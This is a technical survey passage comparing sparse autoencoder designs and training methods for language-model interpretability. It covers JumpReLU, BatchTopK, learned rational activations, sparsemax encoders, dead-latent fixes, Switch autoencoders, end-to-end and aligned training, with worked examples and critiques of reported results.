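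Both papers use a bandwidth of 0.001, after scaling the activations so that their mean squared length is 1. Without the scaling, the right bandwidth would differ from layer to layer. The idealized threshold $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is about 0.024 when $\lambda$ is 0.0006, so the bandwidth would be about 4% of the threshold. Several common kernel shapes gave similar frontiers at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

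Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens.

JumpReLU consistently had a lower delta LM loss than Gated at the same L0. It was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. The paper presents these results as curves without quantifying the gain, but describes JumpReLU as a "mild improvement" on the existing methods.

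The competing methods were reasonably well trained. The TopK autoencoders used the auxiliary loss for dead latents. The Gated autoencoders used either the original loss or a modified one that multiplies each gate value in the L1 penalty by the length of its decoder column. The original loss needed periodic resets of dead latents and still left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20. The modified loss needed no resets, but the two versions had similar frontiers, so dead latents probably don't explain JumpReLU's lead over Gated.

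JumpReLU is also cheap to train. It needs neither the second decoder pass of a Gated autoencoder nor the partial sort that TopK performs on every token. (For the comparison, the researchers used a faster approximate sort for TopK, after checking that it gave similar results.)

The published comparison covers only one language model. The researchers say that preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave very similar results, but they did not include those results.

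### Very frequent latents

JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders both had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did, and JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. Gated autoencoders had about as many latents active on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU did, and considerably more where reconstruction was best. Gated autoencoders therefore have many fairly frequent latents but lack the small group of extremely frequent ones.

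These very frequent latents never exceeded 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 latents out of 131,072. Even a group that small can affect the frontier, because 79 latents each active on 10% of tokens would add about 8 to L0, and all the autoencoders in this part of the comparison had an L0 below 100. In the study, very frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser autoencoders, which also had fewer of them.

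Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders with 16,384 to 524,288 latents on layer 20 of the same model, all with the same $\lambda$. Most latents fired less often in the wider autoencoders, but the group that fired extremely often remained at every width.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of these very frequent latents. They add in a footnote that this might move JumpReLU's frontier back towards that of Gated autoencoders, which may already be close to the best possible without such latents. They did not test this. If they are right, JumpReLU's lead over Gated comes from allowing a few dozen latents that are active on a large share of all text, and a researcher who wants every latent to be interpretable gains little by switching to JumpReLU.

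### Interpretability ratings

Five people rated latents from 81 autoencoders without knowing which design each latent came from. The autoencoders covered the three designs at all nine sites, with L0 values close to 20, 75 and 150. Each rater saw one latent from every autoencoder, with examples from its full range of activations, and judged whether the latent mostly represented a single thing. The 405 ratings were similarly distributed for the three designs.

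An automated test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. For each latent, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation from text that activated the latent to different degrees, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but correlations varied far more among latents of the same design than between the designs' averages. Latents from an untrained autoencoder scored much lower, though clearly above zero. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the explanations, so the scores do not measure how well the explanations hold on new text.

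These tests make it unlikely that a typical JumpReLU latent is much harder to interpret than a typical Gated one, but they provide almost no evidence about the very frequent latents. The human raters saw 135 latents per design, and if at most 0.06% of latents are very frequent, a random sample of that size would contain fewer than 0.1 of them on average.

### Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because it had a slightly better frontier and lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The collection covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. It contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels that most sites have.

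The dictionaries range in width from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents. The narrowest were trained on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Training took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes on disk.

At this scale, the researchers could not tune each autoencoder separately, so they used the same bandwidth and learning rate for all of them. They also scaled the activations at every site to a mean squared length of 1. The original lengths differed by orders of magnitude between sites, so without scaling, the same $\lambda$ would have penalized some sites much more strongly than others.

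In these evaluations, the frontier depended on both the site and the text. FVU was roughly comparable across the three kinds of site, but delta LM loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while a single MLP or attention layer adds only a small part. Reconstruction error was close to zero on the opening tokens of a text and rose quickly over the next few. Delta LM loss was lowest on mathematics exercises, perhaps because they are formulaic, and highest on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English.

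The autoencoders trained on the base Gemma 2 9B also worked on the instruction-tuned version, which is trained to follow requests. When they reconstructed its activations on text it had generated, the language model's loss rose almost as little as it did with autoencoders trained on the instruction-tuned version.

### One ranking for the whole batch

JumpReLU training penalizes each active latent, and L0 depends on the strength of that penalty. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) lets the researcher directly set the average number of active latents per token, $k$. It ranks all the pre-activations in a batch of $n$ tokens together, keeps the $n \times k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes squared error, with the same auxiliary loss for dead latents as in TopK.

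Here is an example with $k = 2$ and a batch of two tokens. The decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so dropping an activation adds its square to the error:

| | Correct activations | TopK keeps | Squared error | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 9.00 | 5, 4, 3 | 0 |
| Token B | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Total | | 4 activations | 9.04 | 4 activations | 0.29 |

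TopK and BatchTopK both have an L0 of 2, but BatchTopK has about a thirtieth of the error. TopK drops an activation of 3 on token A while keeping one of 0.5 on token B. The difference is much smaller in a real model, because tokens rarely differ this much and the directions overlap.

Not every token benefits from BatchTopK, since the share of squared length lost falls from 18% under TopK to zero for token A but rises from 3% to 22% for token B, whose activations have a squared length of 1.29. FVU adds up squared errors before dividing, so tokens far from the mean activation count for more, and BatchTopK favors them. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the small activations matter to the language model.

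JumpReLU can keep the same activations in this example. Its idealized threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so any $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 1 keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1 and removes the others. With perpendicular directions and accurate pre-activations, the two methods solve the same problem, though JumpReLU penalizes each active latent while BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input. They can differ in practice because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, which helps if some latents have larger false positives than others.

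BatchTopK can't use its ranking unchanged once training is over, because a token's active latents would then depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation that survives in each of a number of batches and average these values:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) : z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$, after the ranking. In the batch above, the smallest remaining activation is 1. After training, the autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder with this single threshold for all latents, and its L0 on new text is only approximately $k$.

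### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each autoencoder on 1 billion tokens, with 16, 32 or 64 active latents. The autoencoders had widths from 3,072 to 24,576 for GPT-2 small and a width of 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B.

BatchTopK had lower normalised MSE and lower delta LM loss than TopK on both models at the tested values of $k$. On GPT-2 small with 32 active latents, this was also true at most of the widths.

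The results against JumpReLU were mixed:

| Language model | Normalised MSE | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | BatchTopK better at every L0 | BatchTopK better at every L0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better at every L0 | BatchTopK better at 16 active latents, JumpReLU at 32 and 64 |

So on the larger model, the better reconstruction usually did not lead to better predictions. Bussmann and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable overall. The JumpReLU autoencoders in this test had one-eighth as much training data as those of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and a longer run might have changed the ranking.

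BatchTopK varied the number of active latents as intended, from a single latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active latents were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. But this marker can't explain much of the gain over TopK. In a text of 128 tokens, reducing the marker from 32 active latents to 1 frees only about a quarter of a latent for each of the other tokens.

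BatchTopK's advantage over TopK was also smaller in a later test by Balagansky and colleagues, where the two nearly tied at an L0 of 64 on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The wider dictionaries in that test may have changed the result, or the gain may be small enough to depend on training details.

A second argument for BatchTopK is that, like TopK, it needs no search for $\lambda$. Bussmann and colleagues call this search a major drawback of JumpReLU. But the original JumpReLU paper already includes an alternative penalty for this purpose:

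$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

This penalty applies to any departure from the target L0 and works with the same straight-through estimator. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained with it had L0 values close to their targets and a frontier similar to that of autoencoders trained with the ordinary penalty. BatchTopK is still simpler, since it has no bandwidth and no learned thresholds.

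Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability. They expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar.

### Learning the shape of the activation function

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK differ in which pre-activations they set to zero, but all three leave the rest unchanged, which may not give the best activations. Suppose that latents with a pre-activation of 1 should on average have an activation of 1.1, and those with a pre-activation of 4 should have 3.9. Applying a suitable curve to the pre-activations can make both corrections, which no choice of threshold can do.

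Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, learn such a curve from data. Their activation function is a ratio of two polynomials, with negative values set to zero:

$$\phi(h) = C_{\text{out}}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{9} a_i t^i}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{8} |b_j|\,|t|^j}\right]_+, \qquad t = \frac{h}{C_{\text{in}}}$$

The denominator is always at least 1, so the function always stays finite. All latents share the same curve, so it adds only 20 numbers to the autoencoder (18 coefficients and 2 scales).

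The method starts from an autoencoder that someone else has trained and released. For a ReLU autoencoder, it sets the fraction equal to $t$, which reproduces the ReLU exactly. For a JumpReLU autoencoder, it rescales the latents so that they all share one threshold, then fits a curve that rises steeply there. TopK has no thresholds, so the method uses the average of the $k$-th largest pre-activation as the threshold. These steep curves reproduce the original autoencoder to within 1% to 3% of its error. The last step trains all the weights and the curve together on about 20 million tokens, with a penalty that keeps L0 at its original value.

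Their main results compare each released autoencoder with its upgraded version at nearly equal L0:

| Language model | Original activation function | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Delta LM loss before | Delta LM loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | 51 | 3.0% | 0.142 | 0.101 |
| GPT-2 small | TopK | 32 | 9.3% | 0.114 | 0.096 |
| Pythia-160m | ReLU | 501 | 75.4% | 0.114 | 0.018 |
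| Pythia-160m | JumpReLU | 314 | 5.0% | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Pythia-160m | TopK | 640 | 13.3% | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 1,272 | 69.2% | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 712 | 0.9% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | 640 | 4.9% | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Most of these autoencoders are not very sparse. Pythia-160m's activations have 768 dimensions, so an autoencoder with 640 active latents hardly simplifies them. The relative gain also shrinks at lower L0. For TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160m, it fell from 13.3% at an L0 of about 640 to 0.6% at about 20. The smallest gain in the table, 0.9%, is less than the variation between repeated runs.

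The upgraded autoencoders had extra training as well as a new activation function. To separate the two, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure on Pythia-160m with the curve frozen at its starting shape. They used autoencoders with 4,096 latents:

| Original activation function | L0 | Error of the original | Error after training with a frozen curve | Error after training with a free curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
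| ReLU | about 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | about 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | about 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

(The errors are mean squared errors, multiplied by 100.)

For ReLU, the curve accounts for 93% of the improvement. During training, it came to rise smoothly but steeply near zero, much like the jump in a JumpReLU, so most of the large gain over ReLU is one that thresholds had already provided in 2024. For autoencoders that already had a threshold, letting the curve change lowered the error by only 1.5% for JumpReLU and 4% for TopK, a contribution Yin and colleagues call modest.

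The 9.3% gain over TopK on GPT-2 small stands out because it comes at an L0 of only 32. The frozen-curve test did not cover GPT-2, so this gain may come more from the extra training than from the curve.

Yin and colleagues also prove that a rational activation function can never do worse than ReLU at the same average L0, because it can copy ReLU exactly. Their proof that it does better than JumpReLU and TopK needs further assumptions, mainly that the remaining error depends on the pre-activation in a consistent way across latents, as in the example with 1.1 and 3.9. The proof does not give the size of the gain for a given model, and the small gains over JumpReLU suggest that this dependence is weak in practice.

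The paper checked the latents themselves only with a probing test, in which a simple classifier uses them to identify properties of a text. On Pythia-160m, the classifier was 93.7% accurate with both a ReLU autoencoder and the upgraded version. The paper includes no interpretability ratings.

### Sparsity from an attention rule

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole encoder, using the attention mechanism of transformers, which scores items by their similarity to a query and returns a weighted average of them. Here the query is the activation, and the items are learned concept vectors, one per latent. The model applies one linear map to these vectors for scoring and another for reconstruction, so the encoder and decoder are no longer independent.

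Ordinary attention gives every item a positive weight. Wang and colleagues instead use sparsemax, an existing function that sets low scores to zero:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z)_m = \max(z_m - \tau, 0)$$

For each token, $\tau$ takes the value that makes the weights add up to 1. If the scores are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, then $\tau$ is 0.55 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the top score is 3 instead of 1.2, then $\tau$ is 2 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. A token therefore activates more latents when several scores are close to the highest than when one score is far above the rest.

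This removes both $\lambda$ and $k$, so the researcher no longer has to choose a level of sparsity. But the frontier can't be drawn in the usual way, because the rule determines each autoencoder's L0. A fair comparison would require measuring that L0 and training the other methods to match it.

The experiments on text do not do this. Wang and colleagues used the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They trained the TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with $k = 32$, gave the ReLU-based ones a fixed penalty, and reported the error of each method without its L0. These are the normalised MSE values on OpenWebText for three of the methods:

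| Width | JumpReLU | TopK | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 6,144 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| 12,288 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 24,576 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax had the lowest error at every width, 24% to 64% below the best alternative. But if it used more than 32 latents per token, some or all of this advantage would come from the higher L0. Its gain at matched L0 is therefore unknown.

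The baselines also look poorly trained. TopK's error quadruples when the width doubles from 3,072 to 6,144, although a wider dictionary should reconstruct better. At widths of 6,144 and 24,576, the TopK reconstructions changed the language model's loss by 1.8 and 1.3. The released TopK autoencoder that Yin and colleagues evaluated on GPT-2 small, also with 32 active latents, raised the loss by only 0.114. That autoencoder was wider and was trained on a different layer, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of more than tenfold.

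For images, Wang and colleagues did report sparsity, with a score where higher is better. Sparsemax had a better score and a lower FVU than both TopK and BatchTopK. A ReLU autoencoder reconstructed the images more closely than sparsemax (FVU of 0.098 against 0.129) but had a worse sparsity score (0.928 against 0.979). The comparison has only one point per method, so it does not show whether ReLU or sparsemax would reconstruct better at equal sparsity.

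## Training methods that moved the frontier without a new activation function

Two autoencoders with the same activation function, width and L0 can reconstruct their inputs with very different accuracy if researchers trained them differently. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups moved the frontier by changing the starting weights, the loss or the number of latents. Much of this work began as an attempt to revive latents that had stopped activating.

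### Why latents die

A latent with a ReLU learns only from tokens on which it is active. If a large update early in training pushes its pre-activation below zero on every token, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss or the sparsity penalty, and its weights stop changing. An L1 penalty makes this more likely because it lowers the latent's activation on every token where it is active. TopK has no L1 penalty, but a latent that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient either.

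Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. When they trained a TopK autoencoder with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, without any measures to keep latents alive, up to 90% of them died. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first released in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. In the largest dictionary, only 12 million latents were alive, so about a third of its nominal width contributed to the reconstruction. The other 22 million latents still took up memory and computation.

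### Resampling and ghost gradients

Bricken and colleagues (2023) resampled dead latents. At intervals during training, they reset each dead latent to point at an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The latent was then active on at least that input, so it received gradients again and had a large error to reduce.

The forum post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranks five parts of the recipe for a one-layer language model, judging them by L0 and loss recovered. It puts width first and resampling second. It ranks lowering the learning rate after each resampling and then raising it again third, a step the 2023 study does not include.

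Resampling was less effective in wide dictionaries. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that very large autoencoders could easily have more than half their latents dead in spite of it. Its replacement, ghost gradients, gives dead latents a gradient at every training step:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and record the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$.
2. Run it again using only the latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of their ReLU.
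3. Rescale the output of this second run to half the length of the error vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between the error vector and the rescaled output, scale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

The exponential is needed because a ReLU has no slope below zero. A dead latent with a pre-activation of −2 has an output and a gradient of zero under a ReLU, but both are 0.135 under the exponential. Halving the length in step 3 makes the dead latents' output too small for the error it should match, so the gradient tends to raise their pre-activations until some become active again. (Both scaling factors count as constants when the software computes gradients.)

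Anthropic found very few dead latents with this method, and often none. The autoencoders performed at least as well as those trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic argued that a smaller dictionary full of live latents was often a better use of that computation.

In February, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so ghost gradients had applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had also made little difference in initial experiments on models with more than one layer. By March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful benefit from several earlier interventions, including ghost gradients. The method had therefore partly compensated for a weakness in the rest of the training setup.

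### Matching the encoder to the decoder at the start

Anthropic and Gao et al. both began to initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, one of the changes that replaced ghost gradients. This requires no extra computation. The two directions can diverge during training, unlike in the 2023 autoencoders of Cunningham et al., which used the same matrix for both.

The likely reason this helps is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a latent with unrelated encoder and decoder directions detects one thing and adds another to the reconstruction. If both directions have length 1 and the input has a component of 1 along the encoder direction and none along the decoder direction, an activation of 0.5 raises the squared error by 0.25, and training pushes the activation towards zero. If the two directions match, the same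 activation lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.25, so the latent is useful from the first training step.

Gao and colleagues combined this initialization with an auxiliary loss for latents that die anyway. It resembles ghost gradients but has no exponential and no rescaling to half length. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the main reconstruction's error, the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of it, and the full loss is

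$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. The dead latents learn to supply what the live ones miss. As their pre-activations rise on the relevant tokens, some reach the top $k$ and rejoin the dictionary. The encoder has already computed all the pre-activations, so the extra term adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

In tests on GPT-2 small, these two measures together produced most of the reduction in dead latents. With either one alone, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then fell. Matching directions also substantially lowered squared error. In the largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead.

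### Anthropic's recipes of 2024 and 2025

The 2023 autoencoders closed the scaling loophole in the L1 penalty by fixing the length of every decoder column. In April 2024, Anthropic removed this constraint and put the column length into the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

Each term of the sum is the length of the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction. The penalty is 2λ for an activation of 2 with a decoder column of length 1, and also for an activation of 1 with a column of length 2, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate doesn't lower it.

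This loss has the same best solutions as the old one. Rescaling a trained autoencoder so that its columns have length 1 doesn't change its reconstructions or its penalty, and Anthropic does this before analysing the latents. Any improvement must therefore come from easier optimization. Anthropic believed the new loss was its most important change since 2023, though it had not tested every part of the new recipe separately. The recipe also included matching initial directions, a penalty that rose from zero over the first 5% of training, and a learning rate that fell to zero over the last 20%.

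With these changes, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost gradients. Widening the dictionary, up to several million latents, consistently lowered the loss. The 2023 setup had often failed at large widths, with a higher loss, many dead latents or many near-copies of the same latent.

With the new recipe, a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on the MLP of a one-layer model recovered 96.4% of the loss at an L0 of 39, and 98.3% at an L0 of 100. In 2023, a dictionary of the same width had recovered 94.5% after training on about ten times as many activations. The comparison is loose because the L0 values may not match. The new recipe did not address shrinkage, which Anthropic listed as a remaining problem.

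The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 addresses shrinkage with a JumpReLU and a tanh penalty. Writing $\theta_i$ for the threshold of latent $i$, the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert_2\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}\big(\theta_i - f_i(x)\big)\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

With a column of length 1, an activation of 0.5 already incurs 96% of the maximum tanh penalty, so the middle term roughly counts active latents. The last term applies a very small penalty ($\lambda_P$ is 0.000003) to every inactive latent, which gives it a constant push towards activating. Anthropic found this extremely helpful against dead latents.

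Anthropic starts training with a far denser autoencoder than it wants in the end, setting the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input. It then raises $\lambda_S$ from zero over the whole of training, so every latent receives gradients before the penalty becomes strong. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, Anthropic's window for the threshold gradient is about 3% of the average activation's length, compared with 0.1% in the work of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Anthropic also lets the estimated gradient reach all the weights instead of only the thresholds.

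Anthropic gave no frontier for this recipe, so its advantage over the original JumpReLU training is unknown.

### How much width buys

Keeping latents alive matters because a wide dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0. The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 gives the size of this effect. For a width of $n$ and $k$ active latents, the normalised MSE after full training is

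$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

Only the left-hand exponential depends on width. The right-hand one is the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became. For two widths and two values of $k$, the law gives:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2^17) | 0.220 + 0.199 = 0.42 | 0.159 + 0.177 = 0.34 |
| 16,777,216 (2^24) | 0.100 + 0.199 = 0.30 | 0.054 + 0.177 = 0.23 |

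At $k = 32$, the wide dictionary has a lower error than the narrow one at $k = 128$. The narrow one would need about 270 active latents to match that error, a much larger difference in L0 than the gate made at most sites. The 0.30 figure is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence.

Widening the dictionary improves the frontier partly because each active latent then carries more information. Identifying one latent takes 24 bits in a dictionary of 16.8 million and 17 bits in one of 131,072, so 32 active latents carry about 224 more bits in the larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare squared error between dictionaries of different widths.

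The researchers suggest that the remaining 0.199 at $k = 32$ may come from unstructured noise in the activations, which a sparse dictionary can hardly model.

Even the widest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, lost much of the information GPT-4 uses. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute, even though the autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

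### Buying width with less computation

Increasing the number of latents from $2^{17}$ to $2^{24}$ multiplies the compute per token by about 128. Gao and colleagues estimate that convergence also takes about 23 times as many tokens, so total training compute rises about 3,000-fold. The encoder accounts for most of the compute per token because it has to calculate every pre-activation to identify the active latents, while the decoder needs only the columns of those latents.

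Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid most of this work by dividing the dictionary among several small TopK autoencoders, called experts. For each activation, a small router network computes a probability for every expert, and only the most probable expert runs:

$$\hat{x} = p_{j}(x)\,E_{j}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad j = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

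Choosing an expert has no useful gradient, so the output is multiplied by the probability $p_j$ to give the router a gradient to train on. A second loss term pushes the router to send equal numbers of activations to each expert. With eight experts of 24,576 latents each, the dictionary has 196,608 latents but uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary autoencoder with 24,576.

Mudide and colleagues tested Switch autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, training on about 820 million tokens. With equal compute, the Switch autoencoders had a better frontier than TopK, Gated and ReLU autoencoders on both squared error and loss recovered. They could often match TopK's squared error with about a tenth of the compute.

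At equal total width, mixture-of-experts autoencoders were worse than TopK autoencoders because each expert sees only part of the data, so some latents have to be duplicated across experts. If French text about dogs and French text about taxes go to different experts, both experts need a latent for French. Between 5% and 10% of the decoder columns were near-copies of another column (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in TopK autoencoders.

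The loss at equal width was small in the residual stream and larger elsewhere. These results are for eight experts and 64 active latents:

| Site | Explained variance: TopK | Explained variance: Switch | Loss recovered: TopK | Loss recovered: Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 84.6% | 80.3% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
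| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 78.2% | 73.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 96.1% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

In an automated test, the latents were about as interpretable as those of a TopK autoencoder that used the same amount of computation. Mudide and colleagues did not test whether duplicated latents make it harder to steer a model or trace its computation. They could, because a researcher who switches off one latent for French may leave several copies active.

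### Training on the model's predictions

All the losses so far reward a close match to the whole activation, including the parts that don't affect the language model's output. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a direction with no effect on the output and a component of 1 along a direction that does affect it, and the autoencoder has only one latent available. The squared error is 1 if the latent represents the larger component and 9 if it represents the smaller one, so training on squared error favors the component that has no effect on the output.

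Braun and others proposed end-to-end training in 2024 to change this preference. They put the reconstruction into the language model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions $\hat{p}$ with the original predictions $p$. The loss replaces squared error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

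In the example, this loss favors the component of 1. Braun and others reported that their autoencoders preserved the same share of the model's performance with fewer active latents per token and fewer latents in total.

The improvement is in delta LM loss, and squared error can get worse, so whether the frontier has moved depends on which one is used to measure fidelity. The reconstruction may also produce the right prediction through different computations in the later layers than the original activation did. Braun and others therefore tried a variant that also matches the activations in those layers. Both versions take a lot of compute because every training step runs the rest of the language model forwards and backwards, whereas ordinary training can reuse saved activations.

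In *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) reduced the compute required by training on squared error and adding the divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the delta LM loss, about as much as full end-to-end training. Small adapters attached to the language model gave similar gains, and combining the two added little. Karvonen inferred that autoencoders trained on squared error share an easily corrected error. If so, much of the gain from end-to-end training may not require a different dictionary.

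### Aligned Training

In May 2026, *Aligned Training* returned to the relation between encoder and decoder directions, defining each latent's alignment score as the inner product of its encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder column $d_i$. In published autoencoders for three language models, the scores clustered near 1 and near 0. Latents with scores near 1 were more likely to reappear in a separately trained dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier to explain automatically (0.32).

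The method fixes every score at exactly 1. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$ instead of the encoder direction, which it computes as

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert_2^2}\,d_i$$

With $d_i = (2, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.1, 0.3)$, their inner product is 0.2, so the formula adds 0.2 times $d_i$. The encoder direction becomes (0.5, 0.3), whose inner product with $d_i$ is 1. An input equal to the latent's decoder column therefore produces a pre-activation of 1 before the bias, which is the right value to reconstruct that input.

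The constraint leaves the encoder free to vary in every direction perpendicular to the decoder column, so a latent can still adjust for overlap with other latents. Tying the encoder and decoder matrices removes this freedom. In the paper's tests, tying reduced dead latents but worsened reconstruction, while alignment improved both.

The experiments used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and 50 million training tokens. For ReLU autoencoders, alignment improved the frontier on both models, at all three widths and all four penalties. The paper shows these gains only as curves. About 20% of latents were dead in the smallest standard ReLU autoencoders, and almost none in the aligned ones.

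Those baselines were weaker than they needed to be. Anthropic had used the same length-weighted penalty in 2024 and ended with fewer than 1% of latents dead, though on other models and with 16 times as much data. A budget of 50 million tokens also favors any method that learns quickly. The test with 500 million tokens and 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. There the aligned autoencoder still reconstructed better than the standard one and beat the best checkpoints released with SAEBench, a public benchmark.

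Combining alignment with p-annealing gave mixed results. On Pythia-160M, p-annealing alone left about 73% of latents alive, and adding alignment raised the share to nearly all. The combination also explained more variance at most sparsity levels, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the loss at the sparsest settings.

Every aligned autoencoder is also an ordinary autoencoder with particular weights, so standard training could in principle have found the better solutions, but it did not.

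### How much of the progress came from training

An architecture can appear better than it is if the baseline has many dead latents. Gao and colleagues' law gives a rough estimate of this effect, assuming that dead latents do no harm beyond narrowing the dictionary. If 20% of the latents died in a TopK autoencoder with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 16, it would need an L0 of about 18 to keep the same error. The required L0 would double if about 72% died.

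Gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents as L1 baselines, and moderate numbers of dead latents can't explain this gap. The gap was also large at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, where almost all of one baseline's latents were alive.

The newer architectures also kept their advantage in Anthropic's 2024 comparison, despite less tuning. The size of the advantage is less certain, because L0 is sensitive to the training schedule. In one case, Anthropic trained an L1 autoencoder for twice as long with half as many latents. Squared error and the L1 norm changed by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%. The same result from a new architecture would look like a substantial advance, but this autoencoder probably just had fewer weakly active latents.

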